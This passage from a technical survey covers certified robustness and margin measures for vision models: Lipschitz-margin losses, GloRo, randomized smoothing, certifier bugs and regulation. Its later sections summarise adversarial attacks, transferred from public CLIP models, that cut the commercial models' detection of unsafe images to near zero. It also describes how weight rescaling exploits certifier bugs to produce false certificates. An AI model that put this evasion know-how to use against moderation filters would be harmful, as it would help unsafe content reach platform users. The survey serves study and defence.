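| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |

With a Lipschitz constant of 128, certifying a radius of 36/255 requires a logit margin of about 25.6. A margin of 10 already gives the correct class a probability above 0.999, where the cross-entropy gradient is close to zero, so training almost stops increasing the margin long before it reaches 25.6. With a constant of 1, a margin of 1 over nine tied competitors gives the correct class a probability of only 0.23, so training keeps enlarging the margins, even when this lowers accuracy on harder images.

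### Losses that create margins

Lipschitz-margin training, which Tsuzuku and colleagues introduced in 2018, builds the required margin into the loss. To certify a radius $\epsilon$ in a network with Lipschitz constant $L$, the correct class's logit must exceed every other logit by $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$. During training only, the method subtracts this amount from the correct class's logit before computing the cross-entropy. In a 1-Lipschitz network with a target radius of 36/255, an image with a logit of 0.5 for the correct class and 0.4 for another class counts as an error, because the subtraction lowers the correct class's logit to 0.3.

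Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert later added a temperature $t$. With $m$ as the handicap and $y$ as the correct class, the loss is

$$-t\,\log \frac{e^{(f_y(x)-m)/t}}{e^{(f_y(x)-m)/t} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{f_j(x)/t}}$$

A higher temperature, like a smaller Lipschitz constant in the table above, improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, turned certification into classification. Their GloRo networks have an extra class, $\bot$, which means "not certified". If $c$ is the predicted class and $L_j$ the cross-Lipschitz constant for competitor $j$, the extra score is

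$$f_\bot(x) = \max_{j \neq c}\,\big(f_j(x) + L_j\,\epsilon\big)$$

The extra score is the highest relative score that any competing class could reach within distance $\epsilon$. If $f_c$ is higher, the prediction is certified. With logits of 5.2, 3.1 and −0.4 and both constants equal to 10, the extra score at $\epsilon = 0.141$ is 4.5, so the prediction is certified. At $\epsilon = 0.25$ the extra score is 5.6, so the network outputs $\bot$.

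No training image has the label $\bot$, so ordinary cross-entropy penalizes that output. Training can reduce the penalty by raising the margin or by lowering the Lipschitz constants, which GloRo computes as products of layer norms. On CIFAR-10, this product gave an upper bound of 15.8 on the Lipschitz constant, and a search found a lower bound of 11.0. The product was therefore at most 44% too large. For AlexNet, the product was in the tens of millions.

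Leino and colleagues also prove that if local constants certify a finite set of points for one classifier, there is another classifier that makes the same predictions on those points and certifies them all using only its global constant. The second classifier's score rises steadily with distance from the boundary. The theorem doesn't show that training can find such a classifier.

Newer losses vary how much they enlarge the margin from image to image. EMMA, a 2023 loss that Hu and colleagues also use for LipNeXt, adjusts the handicap for each image according to the closest competing classes. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduced BRONet and a loss that puts less emphasis on images whose margins are already large enough, which leaves more of the network's limited capacity for the others.

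LiST uses the loss with a handicap but chooses the Lipschitz constant automatically. After each epoch, it finds the temperature that would make the network's confidence match its accuracy on held-out images, and divides the constant by that temperature, which tightens the constraint on an overconfident network. On CIFAR-10, the constant settled near 35 whether it started at 0.01 or 10. Matching confidence to accuracy is not enough to produce large certificates. Without a handicap, the network had 86.6% clean accuracy and 34.5% certified accuracy at 36/255. A handicap of 3 changed these figures to 76.9% and 63.1%.

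### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table gives the results in *LipNeXt*, some of which come from earlier work. LiResNet is an earlier residual network from the same research group. "Synthetic" means that training included images from a diffusion model.

| Dataset and $\ell_2$ radius | Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% |
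| | SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% |
| | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| | BRONet, synthetic | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| | LipNeXt, synthetic | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| | BRONet, synthetic | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8% | 14.2% |
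| | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt's figures appear to be the highest published for guarantees that don't depend on random sampling. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for the two radii, so no single network has both 57.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1. Training for the larger radius reduced clean accuracy by 16 points.

The LipNeXt results on CIFAR-10 don't include radius 1. The largest radius reported is 108/255, or 0.42, where the best LipNeXt network has a certified accuracy of 55.8%. The ranking of methods also depends on the radius. Among networks trained without synthetic images, AOL has a certified accuracy of 49.0% at 108/255 and the larger LipNeXt network has 43.3%, although AOL's clean accuracy is 13 points lower.

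Larger networks need more data to benefit from their size. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt further and trained it only on the real CIFAR-10 images, clean accuracy rose but certified accuracy fell. Brau and colleagues cite *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, which found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy. On ImageNet, enlarging the network from one to two billion parameters added only 0.9 points at radius 36/255 and 1.3 points at radius 1.

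### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Leino and colleagues measured both a lower bound on robust accuracy (certified accuracy) and an upper bound (accuracy under PGD) for the same GloRo networks. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Dataset and $\ell_2$ radius | Clean | Under PGD | Certified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.7% | 2.1 points |
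| MNIST, 1.58 | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% | 19.1 points |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% | 10.8 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% | 9.9 points |

For 10.8% of the CIFAR-10 images, PGD found no adversarial example but the certificate didn't rule one out. For each of these images, either a better attack would succeed, or the network is robust and the certified radius is too small to show it. An ordinary network had 85.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 31.9% accuracy under PGD and 0% certified accuracy. GloRo training therefore made the network much harder to attack as well as certifiable.

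The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy remains under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. For SLL networks on CIFAR-10, it was up to 4.5 points at radius 36/255, 9.6 at 72/255, 14.1 at 108/255 and 21.7 at radius 1. One reason the gap grows with radius is that the certificate assumes the margin shrinks at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary, which is less realistic over longer distances. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) found the same pattern in networks that label every pixel.

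A low certified accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network is fragile. Chiron and colleagues' network with a Lipschitz constant of 128 had 0.8% certified accuracy at 36/255 but 32.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.5, a much larger perturbation. Unless AutoAttack greatly overestimated the network's robustness, the certificate covered very few of the images on which the network is robust at 36/255.

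The same study also reports results for an adversarially trained ResNet-18, which had 87.0% clean accuracy and 61.9% under AutoAttack at 0.5. The best Lipschitz network under that attack, LiST with a handicap of 3, had 76.9% clean accuracy and 53.0% under attack. Adversarial training did better on both measures, but it provides no robustness guarantee for any image.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a certified radius for any classifier, without constraining its layers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common class. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that a noisy copy is assigned to the most common and second most common classes.

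The smoothed classifier is also a Lipschitz function once its probabilities are put on a suitable scale. Let $\Psi^{-1}$ convert a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that $\Psi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Psi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$. Moving the image by a distance $d$ moves the centre of the noise by $d/\sigma$ standard deviations. The resulting change in $\Psi^{-1}(p)$ is largest, at exactly $d/\sigma$, for a classifier whose boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to the move, so $\Psi^{-1}(p)$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$.

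The difference between two classes' values then has a constant of at most $2/\sigma$. Dividing the margin by this constant gives

$$r(x) = \frac{\sigma}{2}\,\big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A) - \Psi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Brau and colleagues point out that this is the radius Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.64.

No one can compute $p_A$ exactly for a deep network, so smoothing estimates it from samples and uses a lower confidence limit, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. Hu and colleagues report that smoothing methods typically keep the chance of a false certificate below 0.1%, which they consider too high for security-critical uses. Certifying each image takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes.

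More samples add little to the largest radius that smoothing can certify. If all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, the 99.9% lower confidence limit for $p_A$ is 0.99931, and with $\sigma = 0.5$ the radius is 1.6. With 100,000 copies the radius is 1.9, so ten times the computation increases it by less than a fifth.

Leino and colleagues timed both methods on the CIFAR-10 test set. GloRo took 0.4 seconds to check all the images, while smoothing took over ten hours. Smoothing had higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 (64.2% compared with 58.4%) and on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, but lower on MNIST at a radius of 1.58 and on Tiny-ImageNet.

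Smoothing can also underestimate robustness, because its formula assumes the worst possible base classifier. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) used the base classifier's own Lipschitz constant to get larger radii, which brought certified accuracy closer to accuracy under PGD. But the constant was an estimate, so the larger radii aren't guaranteed.

### False certificates

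A theorem about Lipschitz constants doesn't protect users from errors in the program that computes them. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three such errors in the GloRo software.

To exploit the first, they trained an MNIST network with no protection against attacks, then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. This hardly changes the network's output or its true Lipschitz constant, but a bug made the software compute a far smaller constant. The software reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58. The researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

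The second error was in the certification step, which certified any input whose scores were all equal. Such an input lies on the decision boundary, so its true radius is zero. An attacker who knows the weights can find one by gradient descent, and the software will certify it at any radius. The third error came from rounding. If the weights are tiny, the computed Lipschitz constant can round to zero, which makes the certified radius infinite.

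Even without bugs, power iteration can produce a false guarantee, because it approaches each layer's spectral norm from below. Suppose a layer doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so its norm is 2. Starting from the vector $(1, 3)$, power iteration estimates 1.14, then 1.71, then 1.97. Stopping at 1.71 would turn a true guarantee of 0.5 into a false one of 0.585. Starting from $(0, 1)$, the estimate would stay at 1 forever. A random start almost never gets stuck like this, but it can be close to such a direction and converge slowly.

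Gram iteration avoids this by approaching the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix $M$ with $M^\top M$, which squares the singular values and makes the largest one dominate. After $n$ steps, the bound is

$$\|M\|_2 \leq \big(\|M_n\|_F\big)^{1/2^n}$$

For the same layer, this gives 2.236 at the start, then 2.031 and 2.001. Stopping early makes the certified radius smaller than necessary, but the certificate is still valid.

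Rounding can also affect the weights. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a number format that rounds values by up to about 0.4%. If rounding let each of 32 layers stretch some vector by 0.4% too much, and these errors compounded across layers, the network's constant could be 1.14 instead of 1. A certified radius of 1 would then have to shrink to 0.88. Brau and colleagues warn that with low-precision training, whether the constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole system.

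Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The certifier uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and the proof covers both the program and the mathematics. On an MNIST network trained with GloRo's method, it certified 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the GloRo software. Attacks showed that no valid certifier could have certified over 1.72 percentage points more than the Dafny certifier did.

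The verified certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. On CIFAR-10, computing the constants took hours, and the network had 57.7% clean accuracy and 35.95% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.141. The proof also assumes the network's scores are exact, but a deployed network computes them with rounding error.

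## Attack results as evidence against deployed vision models

Gradient-based attacks can change the predictions of widely used pretrained vision models by altering each pixel value by about one intensity step or less. This proves that the models have tiny input margins on many images. Concluding from this that a system built on them is unsafe to rely on also requires evidence that an attacker can get the perturbation into the system and that the resulting errors would add to the harm that easier attacks and ordinary mistakes already cause. This evidence is fairly strong for services that accept uploaded images and much weaker for traffic-sign recognition.

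### From a small perturbation to an unsafe system

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe three uses of image classifiers where small perturbations could do harm (2026, in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*). A sticker on a stop sign could mislead a self-driving car, an altered picture could slip past a content filter, and an altered face could open a locked gate. The argument that such systems are unsafe has five steps:

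1. An attack finds a tiny perturbation that changes the model's prediction, and does so for most images.
2. The model's scores must therefore change very steeply near ordinary images.
3. The deployed system has the same weakness, even if its owner keeps the weights secret.
4. An attacker can deliver the perturbation through the system's real input, such as a camera or an upload form.
5. The attack does harm that the attacker couldn't do more easily in another way.

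The first two steps concern only the model, and researchers can check them by running it. The others depend on the system and on who would attack it.

### How small the perturbations are

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, attacked standard ImageNet classifiers and CLIP models with the same architectures. CLIP learns from captioned images and classifies an image by choosing the class description that fits it best. The table gives the median $\ell_\infty$ size of the smallest perturbations that DeepFool found on 1,000 ImageNet images. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

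| Model | Median $\ell_\infty$ distance | In intensity steps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.0020 | 0.51 |
| ViT-B/16, standard | 0.0040 | 1.02 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 0.0002 | 0.05 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 0.0009 | 0.23 |

All four medians are small, but the comparison between CLIP and the standard models is less certain. The medians cover all the images, including the about 40% of ImageNet images that CLIP's ResNet-50 misclassifies without an attack. If those images count as distance zero, they lower CLIP's median.

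DeepFool often overshoots the decision boundary, so the true distances are probably smaller than the ones it finds. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues got a median $\ell_2$ distance of 0.31 with DeepFool and 0.09 with their own attack. A distance of 0.09 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 image changes each value by about 0.06 of an intensity step. Adversarial training raised the median to 0.80, which is still only about half a step per value. On CIFAR-10, the medians were similar for a transformer (0.10 for a ViT-B/16) and a convolutional network (0.09 for a wide ResNet).

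The evidence on DINO and its successor DINOv2, which learn from images without labels, comes from attacks with fixed perturbation budgets. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) compared ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. Averaged over several attacks, ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.3% to 34.2% for DINO and from 76.1% to 34.5% for an ordinary network trained with labels. These averages include weak attacks, so they aren't estimates of robust accuracy, but they give no sign that DINO's training improves robustness.

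Stronger attacks on DINOv2 do far more damage. In *Dithering Defense* (2026), perturbations of 3/255 reduced mean average precision to below 1.6% for all three sizes of the model. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) calls DINOv2 "extremely vulnerable" even to attacks that use no information about the task and only push the model's internal features away from their original values.

One exception is *Backbone is All You Need* (2026), which attacked detectors of AI-generated images. No attack succeeded more than 62% of the time against the detectors built on DINOv2, not even PGD with full access. The paper attributes this to the stability of DINOv2's features. But other researchers broke DINOv2 almost completely, so a poorly tuned attack or something specific to the detectors seems at least as likely an explanation.

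These distances imply that the models' scores change steeply with the input. If the standard ResNet-50's margin function falls to zero within an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.0020, its local cross-Lipschitz constant is at least 1/0.0020 = 500 times the logit margin. For the CLIP ResNet-50, the median distance gives a factor of 5,000. The papers don't report the logit margins, so we can't calculate the constant from the distances. The distances also describe only the worst direction.

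Zhang and colleagues call the Lipschitz bounds computable for standard pretrained networks vacuous, so these bounds give no useful lower limit on the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. A successful attack gives an upper limit on that distance, which is enough to argue that a model is fragile.

### Perturbations computed on public models

Companies usually keep the weights of their commercial models secret, so attackers compute perturbations on public models and hope they also work on the commercial ones. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reported success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 with perturbations computed on three public CLIP models. *ADVEDM* (2025) tried to change which objects commercial models detected in an image. Its two attacks succeeded about 20% and 30% less often against GPT-4o, Gemini and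 Claude than against models to which the attacker had partial access.

In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. Their attack alters a photograph so that the public models represent it similarly to a chosen, unrelated picture. It never queries the commercial models while computing the perturbation. An attack counts as successful if another language model judges that the commercial model describes the altered photograph and the chosen picture similarly enough.

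With perturbations of $\ell_\infty$ size 16/255, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average. This size is four times the standard budget for ImageNet, so the perturbations aren't tiny by the field's conventions. On the six models also tested at smaller sizes, the average success rate fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255.

The altered images also misled the models when they answered specific questions, lowering a score for correct answers from 60.7% on the original images to 16.1%. Longer reasoning did not reliably protect the models. With GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate was 64% without reasoning and 70% with a high level of reasoning.

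Attack success rates can change a lot between model versions. The 2025 attack that succeeded over 90% of the time reached only 29.1% against GPT-5.4 in Nie and colleagues' tests. The two papers may have scored success differently, but a gap this large suggests that a result for one version shouldn't be applied to its successor without a new test.

### Why transfer doesn't measure the target's margin

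A perturbation from another model usually points in a poor direction for the target. Suppose the target's margin function is nearly linear and its boundary is an $\ell_2$ distance $d$ away. The attacker moves along the gradient of a public model, which makes an angle $\theta$ with the target's own gradient. Only the part of the movement along the target's gradient lowers its margin, so the attacker reaches the boundary after a distance of

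$$\frac{d}{\cos\theta}$$

With $d = 0.1$ and $\cos\theta = 0.05$, the transferred distance is 2, twenty times the target's input margin. This distance depends on both how close the boundary is and how similar the two models' gradients are.

Wang, Jia and colleagues measured how large this effect can be on models with known weights. They ran the same iterative version of FGSM once with the target's own gradients and once with a substitute model's. The table gives the median $\ell_\infty$ distances.

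| Target | Own gradients | Substitute's gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 0.001 | 0.060 |
| ViT-B/16, standard | 0.004 | 0.800 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 0.001 | 0.221 |

A change of 0.8 covers most of the intensity range, so the standard transformer looks almost immune to transferred attacks, although its decision boundary is only about one intensity step away. The ranking of the models can also change with the source of the gradients. The CLIP ResNet-50 is more fragile than the standard ResNet-50 when each is attacked with its own gradients, but less fragile when both are attacked with the substitute model's gradients.

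The commercial results also depend on the attacker. On the same ten models, with the same margins and at the same perturbation size, the weakest of the seven attacks that Nie and colleagues compared succeeded 0.6% of the time.

A successful transfer still proves that an error exists within that distance. It also shows that the public and commercial models share a weakness, probably because they represent images in similar ways. Nie and colleagues supported this explanation by finding that the image encoders of two open multimodal models had internal representations similar to those of CLIP. A product shares weaknesses with a public model more directly when its developer builds it on that model without changing the weights. An attacker who identifies the public model can compute exact gradients for most of the system, as *Backbone is All You Need* did for its detectors.

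### Traffic signs on the road

An attacker who uploads an image file controls every pixel value, but one who alters only a road sign does not, because the pixels also depend on distance, lighting and the camera. Researchers therefore use visible stickers and posters on signs instead of tiny perturbations.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks of this kind, designed to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs, on four car models from leading US brands. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transferred attacks. In the other two combinations the attack worked every time, so at least one car was vulnerable despite the low average.

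Errors in reproducing the attacks probably don't explain the results, because the reproduced attacks worked about as well as the originals, or better, on the academic models. The researchers think one reason is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed the whole time the car could detect it, while an attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once.

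Suppose a car remembers any sign it detects, has 20 chances to detect one, and the attack succeeds independently at each with probability $p$. A hiding attack must succeed all 20 times, so with $p = 0.9$ its overall chance of success is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to succeed only once, so even with $p = 0.1$ its overall chance is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. Real video frames aren't independent, but the example shows why success on single images can be a poor guide to what a car will do. Accounting for this memory reduced the success rates of some attacks from a published 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

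A later study, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), used a text-to-image model to change the whole look of a sign and had much more success. Two commercial systems displayed the attacker's chosen speed limit or warning sign in 97% of drives. The attack only had to trigger a recognition, which is easier because the cars remember signs they have detected. The tests covered ten drives per scenario, all on a sunny afternoon, so the rate may not hold in other conditions. The study shows that visible changes can fool cars on the market, but it isn't evidence about tiny perturbations.

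### Do attackers need small perturbations?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues objected that research on small perturbations didn't match any real security problem. They found no compelling example of a product or service where an attacker would need a change that people can't notice. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it over. People who stream boxing matches illegally can crop the picture to avoid detection, because their viewers don't mind.

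Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, defend the norm limit because it lets researchers compare methods and because resisting norm-limited attacks is necessary, though not sufficient, for robustness. An attacker who may change an image freely can also make tiny changes, so a model that fails on tiny changes can't be robust against this attacker. They add that even this simplified problem remains largely unsolved.

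The reply works when the attacker can set the pixel values, as with an uploaded image. It doesn't directly apply to a road sign, because the attacker can't produce an arbitrary pattern of half-step changes in the camera image. It also doesn't show that more robustness to small perturbations makes a product safer. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a stop-sign classifier would be better if it gained such robustness but misclassified more ordinary signs. Designers of self-driving cars have to plan for missing signs anyway.

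A related objection is that $\ell_p$ norms don't match how people perceive changes to an image. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but produces a large change in any $\ell_p$ norm, while two changes with the same $\ell_2$ size can look very different. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) calls the norms a "natural starting point" because they are easy to compute and don't depend on the task. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues concede that $\ell_2$ attacks may not be realistic for images, and use them mainly to study the geometry of networks.

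This objection weakens claims of robustness more than claims of fragility. When an attack changes the prediction by shifting each value half an intensity step, the original and altered images are still the same by any reasonable measure of perception.

### Cameras, compression and other processing

Saving an image to a file would remove many of the smallest perturbations, because rounding to whole intensity steps removes any change smaller than half a step. This would erase the median perturbations for both CLIP models in the first table. A perturbation of one full step per value remains after rounding, however, and is 4 to 20 times as large as those medians.

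Stronger processing can remove larger perturbations. *Dithering Defense* reduces each colour value to a few levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. Under the strongest attack tested, this raised mean average precision from near zero to 72.0% for the small DINOv2 model and 88.9% for the large one. But the attacks did not account for the dithering, and attackers who know about a processing step can often get around it, as they did with the earlier defences that masked gradients.

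Nie and colleagues got their attack past whatever processing the commercial services apply, without knowing what it was. So although processing is a good reason to doubt that the very smallest perturbations matter in practice, it is only a weak reason to trust a system against somewhat larger ones. Neither result involved a camera, which also changes the angle, focus and lighting.

### Worst cases and ordinary mistakes

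A model that fails under a tiny adversarial perturbation may still make few mistakes in normal use. *Beyond Classification* (2025) found that DINOv2 coped well with blurred, flipped, compressed and grayscale images, while a plain PGD attack ruined its performance. PGD aims at the directions in which the model is most sensitive, while blur and compression do not.

Adversarial robustness and robustness to natural changes in images can rank models differently. CLIP's ResNet-50 had a median adversarial distance a tenth of the standard ResNet-50's. Yet Wang and colleagues found the CLIP model more accurate on six of seven sets of natural images that differed from ImageNet, such as sketches and video frames. On artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, it classified 60.5% correctly, compared with 35.1% for the standard network. Some of this advantage may come from test images that were also in CLIP's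 training data. Even so, it would be a mistake to choose between these two models by adversarial distance alone if nobody is likely to attack them.

Ordinary error rates are just as incomplete for a system that people do have reasons to attack. Nie and colleagues asked two commercial models to say whether images contained illegal, violent, sexual or shocking content. The table shows the share of unsafe images that each model detected.

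| Model | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.3% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.7% | 1.0% |

Without any attack, one model missed about a quarter of the unsafe images and the other missed about a third. A test on ordinary images would have revealed those failures but not the much higher miss rates under attack.

Image moderation is also where all five steps of the argument have the most support. The person uploading an image controls its pixel values, may have a strong reason to evade the filter, and can compute the perturbation using only public models. The change can be noticeable as long as the content stays recognizable. However, the result covers only two general-purpose models used as filters. A platform that also relies on human reviewers, user reports or matching against known images could catch much of what these models miss.

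For traffic signs, the argument from tiny perturbations fails because it doesn't show that an attacker could get them into the camera's image. Evidence against a particular car has to come from road tests with visible changes to the signs. For a system whose inputs nobody has a reason to tamper with, such as one that sorts a museum's own photographs, errors on representative images are much better evidence than attack results. But even there, attack results show that a correct answer on one image doesn't guarantee a correct answer on another that looks identical.

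## Margin and Lipschitz measures as evidence for deployed vision models

Developers can use margins and Lipschitz constants to argue that a model is robust overall, that its answer on a particular image is stable, or that its errors on a task stay below some limit under attack. The evidence is strongest when it includes a proved Lipschitz bound for the deployed network, but even then it applies only to small perturbations in one norm. The EU AI Act's robustness requirement doesn't mention either measure and won't apply to high-risk systems before December 2027.

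### Scores for a whole model

The mean certified radius over a test set can be a misleading summary of a model's robustness, because a few very stable images can raise it without making the other predictions any safer. Suppose one model has a certified radius of 0.8 on half its test images and zero on the rest, while another has a radius of 0.35 on every image. The first model has the higher mean, 0.4, but only half of its predictions are certified at a perturbation size of 0.3, compared with all of the second model's. Reporting the share of images certified at a stated radius avoids this problem, provided the developer chooses the radius before seeing the results.

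A low Lipschitz constant by itself is even weaker evidence, because the constant depends on the scale of the logits. An estimate from sampled gradients, as in CLEVER, may also be too low. Anyone claiming robustness should therefore report the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant and say whether the constant is a proved upper bound.

### What standards and regulators ask for

The standard closest to this kind of evidence is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). Its second part, ISO/IEC 24029-2, covers formal methods, which prove properties of a network mathematically. It defines stability as the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change, and sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies. Certified radii roughly measure stability and Lipschitz constants roughly measure sensitivity, but neither appears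 in the definitions or the rules for stability.

Under the standard, a developer can ask whether the output's variation stays below a threshold or how large the stable domain is. A certified radius partly answers the second question for a single image. But a stability criterion must hold over the whole stated domain, "not just for a specific set of examples" such as a validation dataset. If the domain is every street scene a car's camera might record, a mean radius over test images doesn't meet the criterion. Comparing two networks fairly also requires the same task, domain and objective, which rules out comparing one network's $\ell_2$ radius with another's $\ell_\infty$ radius.

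The ISO/IEC standard is voluntary, while Article 15 of the EU AI Act will be binding for high-risk systems. The Act, as adopted in 2024, requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against adversarial examples. Article 15 doesn't specify a perturbation size or mention margins, Lipschitz constants or certified radii.

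These duties don't apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing many of them entered into force on 27 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to give companies access to the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements apply.

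In response to the Act, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal, NPA 2025-07, covers systems that assist people and systems that collaborate with them. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation.

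The rulemaking builds on EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) listed the proposal and a proposed third issue of that guidance. EASA names no particular measure of robustness in its summary of the proposal. A developer could offer certified radii as evidence to a regulator, but would have to justify the choice of norm and radius for its system.

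### The logit margin as a check on each input

An operator can't tell from a score for the whole model which answers to distrust. Ngnawé and colleagues tested whether the logit margin, which takes a single forward pass to compute, can identify images close to the decision boundary. They call a model margin-consistent if the logit margin and the input margin rank every pair of images in the same order.

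They prove that a model must be margin-consistent for this check to work perfectly at every perturbation size. Suppose image A has a smaller input margin than image B but a larger logit margin. At a perturbation size between the two input margins, A is vulnerable and B is robust. Any cut-off on the logit margin that flags A also flags B.

To see how close real models come to this ideal, the researchers used the FAB attack to estimate input margins for 10,000 test images on each of 32 adversarially trained CIFAR models. They computed the Kendall rank correlation, which is the share of image pairs that the two margins rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.86 for 30 of the models. A correlation of 0.86 means that about 93% of pairs are in the same order.

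For these 30 models, a cut-off that caught 95% of the images vulnerable at 8/255 also flagged 12% to 33% of the robust ones. The other two models had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.43, and the same check flagged about 83% of their robust images. One of the two had the third-highest robust accuracy of the 19 CIFAR-10 models, so low robustness doesn't explain these results.

The two exceptions were models trained with MMA and DyART, which both directly enlarge input margins. Such training may change input margins without a matching change in logit margins, but the study didn't test this, and two models are too few to establish it.

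For these two models, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict the input margin from the features in the classifier's last hidden layer. They used 5,000 training images whose margins they had estimated with an attack. The correlations rose to 0.57 and 0.62, and the false alarm rates fell to 51% and 33%.

A small Lipschitz constant $L$ for the margin functions doesn't ensure the right ranking, because it gives only an upper limit on the logit margin:

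$$m(x) \leq L\,d_{in}(x)$$

With $L = 1$, one image could have an input margin of 0.5 and a logit margin of 0.4, while another has an input margin of 1 and a logit margin of 0.2. Both satisfy the inequality, but the image farther from the boundary has the smaller logit margin. This reversal can also occur when $L$ is smaller.

Guaranteeing the ranking also requires a lower limit on how fast the margin shrinks. If the ratio of logit margin to input margin is between $a$ and $L$ for every image, then logit margins correctly order any two images whose input margins differ by more than a factor of $L/a$. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that many robust networks approximately meet this condition because their hidden layers roughly preserve distances in the directions that lead to the boundary. In support, they found that the distance between an image's features and those of its nearest adversarial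 example correlates with both margins.

The check doesn't prove anything about an individual image. The researchers measured the correlation on ordinary test images. They left images from other sources and inputs designed to fool the check to later work. They observed that the adversarial examples from FAB had small logit margins, so the check would flag them. But FAB searches for points just across the decision boundary, where small margins are expected, and an attacker could produce a larger margin by moving further past the boundary.

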